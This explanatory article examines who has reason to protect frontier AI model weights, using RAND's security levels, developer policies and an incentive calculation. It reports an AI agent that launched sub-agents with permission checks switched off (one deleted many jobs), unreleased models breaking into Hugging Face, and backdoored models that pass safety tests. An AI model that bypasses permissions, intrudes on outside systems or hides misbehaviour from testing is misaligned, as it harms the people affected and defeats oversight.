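# Who has reason to protect frontier AI model weights: developers, states and firms

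## What model weights are, who might steal them and how well they are guarded

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are numbers that its developer sets by training it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into lists of numbers, combines them with its weights in layer after layer of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is nonsense. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or fragment that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. The final values are the product of the developer's spending on computing power, data and research, and they are stored in files that anyone with sufficient access can copy.

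Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, mostly keep their models' weights on guarded servers and sell access to the models. A thief who copied the weights would have the model itself. The developer would lose part of its lead, and its investors would lose part of what they paid for. Customers and governments might face attackers using the same model that customers rent. These parties would lose different amounts, and researchers disagree about whether their separate interests will produce enough protection.

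### From a file of numbers to a working model

The simplest kind of layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is the incoming list of numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a further list of learned numbers (the biases), and y is the list that goes on to the next layer. The term "weights" usually covers all the W's and b's together. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills a two-terabyte file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which gave the field most of its vocabulary, also put the frontier models of that time in the terabytes. It was published by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States with long experience of national security work.

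The size of model weights helps defenders because large files take longer to steal. Transferring two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and six months at one megabit per second. A developer that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding its weights therefore has more time to notice exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of weights out of its systems.

Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At those rates, the cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, and Protothema, a Greek news outlet, now writes of billions of dollars in investment behind the most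 powerful models. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs computing hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the plan of the layers and how they connect. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids most of the safeguards around the original, because many of them are separate software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is about the company's assessment of its own risks. Fable 5 runs behind a broader set of classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the classifiers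 or an invitation.

Other safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief gets them too. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but a thief can weaken or remove the refusals by training the model further on examples of compliance. The developer cannot suspend, monitor or correct a copy on somebody else's machines, though it can suspend a customer's account within minutes.

### Closed weights, open weights and distillation

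Closed weights stay on servers that the developer controls or approves, which can include a cloud provider's data centre or a customer's own premises. Users send requests and receive answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), and never handle the file. Open weights are published for anyone to download. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, they appeal to companies because a company can run the model on its own machines, keep sensitive material in-house and pay a fraction of frontier prices. But the developer permanently gives up control over how the model is used. RAND observes that once weights are public, securing any particular copy has no further value, so protection against theft matters only for closed weights.

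Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on part of the second model's ability without access to its weights. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* describes how the distiller sends the stronger model thousands of carefully built queries, collects the responses and trains a cheaper rival on them.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that distillation gets round the defences US companies have built for their weights (CNAS, 2026). But distillation, unlike theft, requires the ability to query the model. Anthropic told Axios that it does not intend to release a system it labels Model 2, which it uses heavily for its own coding and data generation (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An outsider without access to Model 2 cannot distil it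 and would have to get inside the company's systems or obtain the weights.

### Who might try, and what each level should withstand

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists. It used their judgments to build two matching scales. The first sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), based on what the attacker can bring to a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research know-how, reproduces the definitions in full.

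| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
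| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

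The second scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), and each level has the same number as the class of attack it should stop. A system at SL3, for example, can "likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders. RAND words the top two levels more cautiously. A system at SL4 is likely to thwart *most* standard operations by leading cyber powers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations.

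The levels are cumulative. SL1 is the security a company gets from modern cloud services with sensible settings, which RAND considers sufficient only against trivial attackers. At SL2, the company follows industry best practice without gaps. It keeps weights on servers and off laptops, logs every sensitive interaction, and has outsiders review its security. At SL3, it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that hinders copying, and adds two independent layers of defence. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing, even from the machine's operator. SL5 goes further, towards the measures a company would need if a major state made stealing its weights a top priority.

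Insiders (employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access, by choice or under pressure) are hard to place on this scale. RAND put them in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A company can therefore be strong against outside criminals and weak against its own staff, yet appear to fall just short of SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

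For an intelligence service that has already paid for its tools, informants and stock of undisclosed software flaws, one more operation costs far less than the budget in the table, because it can use them again. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4-level operations a year. A state could therefore send an attacker that SL3 was not designed to stop even if a company's weights were not among its few highest priorities.

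RAND counted 38 routes to the weights in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, distillation among them
- unusual forms of access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

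Defending well against one category of attack does not protect against the others. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably feasible for OC4 or OC5 attackers but not for those at OC3 or below. These eight account for much of the difference between SL3 and the levels above it.

RAND offered its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts agreed fairly well about attackers up to OC3 but much less about states, where the evidence is secret. RAND also mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and work covertly. A developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against domestic companies would find its weights harder to protect than RAND's security levels imply.

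### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how the two companies handle security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). On either assessment, the two companies can expect to hold off most criminals but not a capable state.

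Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The objection has some force, because an outside assessor can read policies and interview people but cannot test whether a rule that two people must approve each access to the weights is followed in practice. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that judging which real systems meet which security level is difficult and even controversial. But the lack of access could lead to error in either direction, since an assessor could miss weaknesses as well as controls that the company keeps quiet about.

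OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security on which government and industry have to cooperate. In these replies, as Protothema reported them, neither company claimed to have reached SL4.

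In its second Risk Report, Anthropic had already conceded that its safeguards do not cover some highly capable attackers. The report was published on 14 August 2026 and covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Its appendix on weight security concerns the safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a label from its own policy that is separate from RAND's SL3. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic designed them against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that chain together several zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop those last two kinds of attacker.

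In RAND's terms, this scope is close to what the Financial Times reported. It covers the outside attackers in OC3, the syndicates and industrial spies, but leaves out at least the more capable insiders. RAND's own example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who could well count as sophisticated. Any rater would put a company with that scope at SL3 or slightly below. Anthropic's concession is stronger evidence than the anonymous sourcing, because the company knows its own systems and has no obvious reason to understate their strength. Its remark about its competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic is an outsider to those companies, much the same limitation it complains of in RAND.

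Anthropic lists ten controls in the appendix. They include limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, lists of the only programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and central monitoring for anomalies. Several match measures on RAND's list. Approval by more than one person belongs to SL3, and the bandwidth limit would belong to SL4 if hardware enforced it. An intruder with enough privileges can lift a limit that exists only in software. Outsiders cannot judge how well the ten controls work, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six and did not disclose which six.

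Anthropic also expects the problem to grow, for three reasons. First, new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, models improve faster than defences, and attackers benefit from the models. Third, each step that closes an easier route to a model's abilities, such as stricter customer checks or defences against distillation, makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. If that is right, a developer that succeeds against distillation will need to protect its weights better.

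### Thefts, leaks and espionage so far

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports from March 2023 about a Meta language model and from January 2024 about a model from the French company Mistral. These leaks are poor evidence of how well a frontier developer's guarded servers would withstand a determined intruder, because neither leak is known to have begun with one.

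The espionage cases since then concern other kinds of secrets. US prosecutors have won a conviction against a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets. The case shows that an insider can take valuable AI material out of one of the world's largest technology companies. But a trade secret can be a chip design, code or internal documents, so the conviction is not evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

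In October 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in a meeting room at the company's San Francisco offices. Executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government. The Justice Department alleges that the recorder was in a USB port behind a television, wrapped in toilet paper, according to Asianet Newsable. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to supplant American leadership, but did not say that a state was behind it.

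Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that audio surveillance can be enough to steal research ideas, since a short conversation may contain the whole idea, but is only one step in a far more complicated operation to steal weights. A microphone cannot pick up the two terabytes of numbers that make up the weights. If the allegation is true, an insider was willing to spy inside a frontier developer, and there was a gap in the physical security of its offices. The case is not direct evidence about the security of the servers where OpenAI keeps its weights.

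Anthropic has disclosed two lapses of its own that came closer to its models. In April 2026, after an outside tip, it confirmed that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key let them use several models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or breached the core networks. This kind of access ends when the company cancels the key.

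In the other lapse, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, in a setting that Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. According to rud.is, the company found out because of the deletion, and without records it could not confirm its belief that the agent had made an honest mistake. Nothing suggests that weights were at risk, but the episode shows that activity under an employee's legitimate access can leave no trace, which is what an insider would look for. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the permission bypass, though its monitoring still does not cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters.

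There is a more direct report of theft, but it is second-hand. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying the security of AI data centres. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025, national security officials and data-centre operators told them about one attack on a leading US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. TIME does not identify the company or the stolen property, which could have been weights or something much less valuable.

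None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer. The press accounts of the December 2026 assessments focus on how exposed OpenAI and Anthropic are, but they report no such theft either. For the lower classes of attacker, the lack of reported thefts is mildly reassuring, since a criminal who held a frontier model would probably try to sell it, publish it or demand a ransom.

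For states it is worth much less. Chinese operations have breached Microsoft and the US State Department, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* notes, so at least one state can penetrate well-defended organisations. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that wanted the model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer would still have its file, and might not know that a copy existed unless its logs had recorded the copying.

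## The view that the interests already point the same way

A theft of model weights would harm the developer, its investors, the cloud companies that host the weights, its business customers and its home government. On one view, this shared interest will lead them to provide most of the protection worth having without a law requiring it.

This view depends mainly on the developer, which decides how its servers are set up and who may access the weights. If the developer would lose enough if the weights were stolen, it will pay for most of the worthwhile security measures for its own sake, even if others would lose still more.

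### What each party stands to lose

The developer would lose sales to whoever exploited a stolen copy of its model. The Cipher Brief describes how a Chinese company could distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones, avoid the research costs and the effect of US export controls on chips, and undercut the original developer. It calls unreleased models especially valuable targets, partly because developers use some of them to help build the next generation. A thief who took one would catch up on the developer's future products as well as its current ones.

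The developer would also lose trust, including that of government buyers. In April 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive asking him to explain recent leaks of the company's source code and changes to its internal safety policies. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) linked the letter to the growing use of AI companies' tools in defence and intelligence. Gottheimer warned of risks to national security even though the leaks did not involve the model itself. A developer that lost its weights could expect harder questions from agencies deciding whether to keep buying from it.

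Investors have a great deal of money at risk. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each valued at nearly $1 trillion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. If a theft would destroy a tenth of the value of a $1 trillion company, cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion to its shareholders (0.01 × $100 billion). The tenth is an assumption, and shareholders cannot easily check whether the chance has fallen. But if the loss would be anywhere near that large, a developer has reason to spend heavily on security even if it ignores everyone else's losses.

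Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon rent out data centres where developers train and run their models. Customers use these data centres because they believe their files are safe there. If an intruder stole a frontier model from one, every other customer would have reason to doubt that their own files were safe, and the weakness the intruder used might have exposed them too. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so each could also lose as an investor.

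Many business customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples from their own work. The resulting weights contain some of the customer's know-how, and they may be stored in the same systems as the original weights and the customer's uploaded documents. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single security programme covers model weights, training data and customer data. Customers are exposed even if a thief takes only the original weights, because an attacker with a private copy can test thousands of malicious inputs unobserved, then use the successful ones to attack products built on the same model.

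Even so, customers probably have the weakest interest of the group in protecting the weights. They can switch suppliers, and a theft that produced a cheap rival might lower their bills. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because of their low cost, customisability and near-frontier performance. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If both findings are right, some American businesses are already saving money by using models whose abilities were partly copied from American ones.

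The home state has the broadest stake. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argued in December 2026 that the United States can regulate and tax AI only if the best AI is American, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). American regulators and tax collectors could not reach a stolen model running in China.

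A theft would also weaken the state's control over dangerous capabilities. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, and its definition covers the storage of models as well as their use. A government can press a developer to restrict a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it has no such power over a thief. The Cipher Brief notes that China's military already uses American open models and predicts that it will use stolen ones too.

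The parties' interests are closest on sabotage. An intruder with access to a model during training might alter it so that it passes safety tests and misbehaves later. The Cipher Brief points out that researchers have already built such models as a demonstration. If that happened, the developer, its customers and any government agency using the model would all be running the altered version, and none of them would gain from it.

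### What developers have promised

Developers' published policies show how much of this responsibility they accept. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the ASL-3 standard, but that it had started to put the standard in place because it expected that models in the near future might require it. To meet the standard's security requirement under the version of the policy then in force, the company had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights.

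Some of the controls go well beyond ordinary corporate security. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it would plant fake model weights as bait for intruders, give researchers tools that don't require direct access to the real weights, and sweep its premises for surveillance devices. No law required this level of detail, and a company that cared only about appearances could have promised much less.

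However, Anthropic also narrowed the standard in May 2025, the month it activated it. Until then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, a change that Anthropic (2026) describes as minor. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee is one of the threats a government would most want a developer to stop. Anthropic had promised protection against the attackers it thought it could handle, a smaller group than the attackers its home state worries about.

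OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and by default restricts outgoing connections from the environments where its models run. It screens and monitors employees and contractors, and outside assessors check its controls. But OpenAI does not specify which class of outside attacker, such as criminals or states, these measures should stop. Because OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy Californian and European law, the document is also weaker evidence of what the company would promise voluntarily.

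In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. A critic's analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability.

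A developer that is worried about what its own models might do has a further reason to pay for weight security, because containing a model and protecting its weights from thieves require some of the same controls, such as limits on outgoing traffic. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Other unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that these events had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

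Google DeepMind and Meta publish frameworks of the same general kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. For risk treatment, the category that includes security against theft, the median was 21%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a low score may still have good security. The 54% figure gives some support to the shared-interest view, because at least one company had voluntarily committed to each of the practices behind it, though no company had committed to them all.

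Anthropic has gone further than most in linking its own security to the nation's, both stating a shared purpose and asking for help. When it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that a company acting alone might be unable to reach the highest levels of protection. It cited RAND's view that stopping the top operations of the most capable states would probably take help from the national security community.

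Members of Congress from both parties want to know how well AI models are protected. At a hearing in April 2026, a witness said that the United States was not in a position to safeguard its model weights against China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). Two weeks later, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insiders, and whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. Khanna, the select committee's ranking member, sent his own letters to five developers on 30 September.

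The senators also asked whether the companies had policies for notifying the government of security threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). After a theft, the government's and the developer's interests could diverge on this point. The government would want to know at once, to prepare for attacks that used the model. The developer would also want to know, but might prefer that its customers and investors did not find out.

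### The case for voluntary protection

People who think the interests are aligned usually prefer voluntary action, partly because developers know their own systems well enough to tell which restrictions would stop a thief and which would only slow their researchers. Developers can also keep the details secret. Anthropic published its 2024 plan only in outline because a fuller account could have helped attackers, and a detailed public rule would carry the same risk.

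Threats and models also change faster than legislation. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and an early change shows why a company might want the freedom to revise its own rules. The first version required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were improving the tests, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If a statute had set the three-month deadline, finishing three days late would have broken the law.

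But the exclusion of more insiders came about through the same quick process, which lets a company loosen its policy in weeks as well as tighten it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. The researchers accept that this discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but outsiders then find it hard to predict what a company will do or to check that it has kept its word.

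The remaining argument is that developers who neglect security would suffer from a theft, so a regulator does not need to punish them. Public scores like those of Stelling and colleagues could add pressure before a theft, since investors and business customers can use them to compare companies. But a developer faces no punishment for a theft nobody detects, and it might attribute a rival's sudden progress to distillation or good research.

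There is also little sign that lesser breaches have done developers much financial harm. An intruder compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, as The Cipher Brief recounts. Three years later the company was worth nearly $1 trillion. This suggests that a developer could have serious security weaknesses for years without suffering financially, though investors might still react to the theft of a model, because weights are more valuable than design details. Khanna shares American developers' goal of staying ahead of China, but in the same December speech he said that "AI companies will not regulate themselves".

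### Who pays for what everyone wants

The developer, the cloud company and the government can all want the weights to be safe while each prefers that another pay to protect them. The developer can argue that stopping foreign intelligence services is the government's job, and the government can answer that a company worth nearly $1 trillion should guard its own property. The cloud company will provide stronger isolation if somebody pays for it. Each has a reason to wait for the others, and the weights are less secure in the meantime.

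The best reply is that only a handful of developers and cloud companies and one government are involved, and they can put security into the contracts they are already negotiating with one another. Cost-sharing tends to fail in large groups, where nobody notices who has not paid, but this group is small. Developers would also buy some of the measures anyway, since encryption and access controls protect customer data as well as weights.

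The government can also contribute information and powers that only it has. The Cipher Brief proposes classified briefings on who is targeting developers, and voluntary guidelines modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The House Homeland Security Committee also recommends sharing information about threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government can sanction Chinese companies that steal American intellectual property, which would make the thieves bear some of the cost.

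According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, several companies agreed in May 2026 to let the government review models before release, and officials do not block the releases. The agreement shows that the two sides can bargain without a statute, although it concerns what models can do, not how well companies guard them.

Bargains of this kind are easiest when neither side has to give up much. They are harder for measures that matter mainly against a capable state, because those measures are expensive and can slow a developer's own research. The Cipher Brief favours voluntary guidelines but concludes that companies cannot deal with state attackers alone. The government would probably have to offer money or something else of value in return for those measures, and a developer that expects such an offer has a reason to delay its own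 spending.

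## The view that developers left alone will protect too little

Developers have strong reasons to protect their weights, but critics of the voluntary approach argue that these reasons are not enough to make them secure the weights against a capable state. A developer compares the price of a security measure with the losses it would itself avoid. If most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people (an external cost, in economists' terms), the developer will turn down measures that would be worth their price to the country as a whole.

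According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), AI companies and their lobbyists, innovation-minded policymakers and some conservatives claim that firms already have strong incentives to act responsibly. Those who disagree include former White House officials and researchers whose job is to test AI companies' defences.

### Who bears the harm and who pays to prevent it

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, argues that market forces will not produce enough protection, for two reasons. The first is that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system. A foreign state might, for example, plant hidden flaws in a model for use in a future war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. The developer would not want the sabotage, but it has little financial reason to pay for finding it. The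 second reason is that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not.

The external-cost argument also applies to theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that reputational, legal and commercial pressures push developers to release their models safely, and that thieves would face none of them. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the loss.

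*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefits, such as a lower risk to national security, spread across society. It estimates that with private investment a developer can reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. It calls for public money to cover part of what companies cannot justify commercially.

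So if the argument is right, developers will do a good deal to protect their weights and then stop. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, made the same prediction in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024. He thought existing incentives might carry companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He had seen these incentives work at Anthropic, where he was one of two part-time members of the security team in 2022. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen people.

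Progress since then has been slow. Ladish guessed that most companies were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants to give American developers the option of running at SL5. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still rated at or just below SL3. These are rough judgments by different people and cannot establish a precise trend, but on these estimates two of the world's most valuable developers have gained at most one level in nearly three years.

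Free Press Journal quotes Anne Neuberger, who once ran intelligence operations for the National Security Agency and has served as a deputy national security adviser, as saying that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". According to Faisal, she also sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security, though the press accounts give no spending figures. External costs would explain such a mismatch without any dishonesty, since a company can sincerely believe that a theft would be a catastrophe for the world and still spend only what its own losses justify. CNAS (2025) also concludes that the private sector lacks the commercial incentives to manage the risks of advanced AI in the national interest.

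Some people who make this case would profit if governments acted on it. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks that test defences) to frontier developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo (not the Nevo of the SL5 essay) founded the company and own shares in it. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, including those on audits, red-teaming standards and public-private partnerships. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

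Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper's rankings. Fourteen participants scored the proposals at the workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness, while partnerships and audits made the top ten for importance but not for cost-effectiveness. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial stake and asked them whether the method or the recommendations favoured the conflicted parties. The conflict of interest is a reason to treat the rankings with caution, because they depend on who took part and what the organisers asked. It matters less for the reasoning about external costs, which readers can check themselves.

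### A worked example

The reasoning can be written as a short calculation. Suppose that a developer spends s dollars on protecting a model's weights, and that the probability of theft falls as spending rises:

p = p0·exp(−s/k)

Here p0 is the probability of theft without the extra spending, and k measures how expensive protection is. If k is $100 million, every $69 million spent halves the risk. Each percentage-point reduction in risk therefore costs more than the one before, since the first $69 million might take the risk from 30% to 15%, and a later $69 million only from 2% to 1%.

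If L is the developer's own loss from a theft, the developer wants to minimise p·L + s, its expected loss plus its security spending. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives s* = k·ln(p0·L/k), which leaves a theft probability of k/L.

If p0 = 0.3, k = $100 million and the private loss is $2 billion, the developer spends about $179 million and accepts a 5% risk of theft. Those three inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If the total loss, including the harm to everyone else, is $20 billion, the best spending for society is about $409 million, which leaves a risk of 0.5%.

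Spending the additional $230 million would prevent $900 million of expected loss, but the developer would bear only $90 million of that loss. A well-informed developer that acts in its shareholders' interests will therefore not spend the money.

Security can also slow development. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, lists isolating systems from external networks and restricting employees' access among the necessary measures, and Free Press Journal reports that these could slow work on models. Thiergart warns that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes, where staff see only what their own task requires, would reduce productivity more than AI companies could accept. If every dollar spent on security also loses the developer a dollar through delay, protection costs it twice as much. It then spends about $110 million and leaves a 10% risk.

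| What the calculation counts | Best spending | Risk of theft left | Expected loss left, to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss ($2 billion) | $179 million | 5% | $1 billion |
| Developer's own loss, with delay | $110 million | 10% | $2 billion |
| Total loss ($20 billion) | $409 million | 0.5% | $100 million |
| Total loss, with delay | $340 million | 1% | $200 million |

The last row counts delay as a loss to society, which is right if customers have to wait longer for a useful model. If they buy from a rival in the meantime, the delay hurts the developer but not the country, and the best level of spending stays at $409 million.

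The shortfall depends on k and on the ratio of the total loss to the private loss. In the example the ratio is ten, so the shortfall is k·ln(10), or $230 million. People who think that interests already align would choose a much larger private loss. If L were $100 billion, the loss assumed earlier for shareholders in a $1 trillion company, the developer would voluntarily spend about $570 million and leave a risk of only 0.1%. The total loss would then have to reach $1 trillion to produce the same shortfall. The two sides can therefore accept the same formula but disagree about how much of the loss falls on the developer.

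They can also disagree about k. If protection were ten times as expensive, with k at $1 billion, a developer facing a $2 billion loss would spend nothing extra, because the first dollar would prevent only 60 cents of its expected loss. The best amount for society would still be about $1.8 billion. If the measures up to SL3 are cheap and those needed for SL5 are expensive, the same company could buy nearly all of the first group and none of the second, which would fit Ladish's prediction.

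If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, their security is weaker than we would expect if they stood to lose $100 billion and protection were cheap. They may expect to lose less, protection may be more expensive, or they may have misjudged the risk. It is also possible that money is not the main constraint, since the formula assumes that a developer can buy protection immediately, while much of SL5 depends on years of research.

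### How much of an expected loss is worth spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied this decision in 2002 for companies protecting any kind of information. They examined two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach. For both, the most profitable level of spending never exceeded 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company could expect if it spent nothing.

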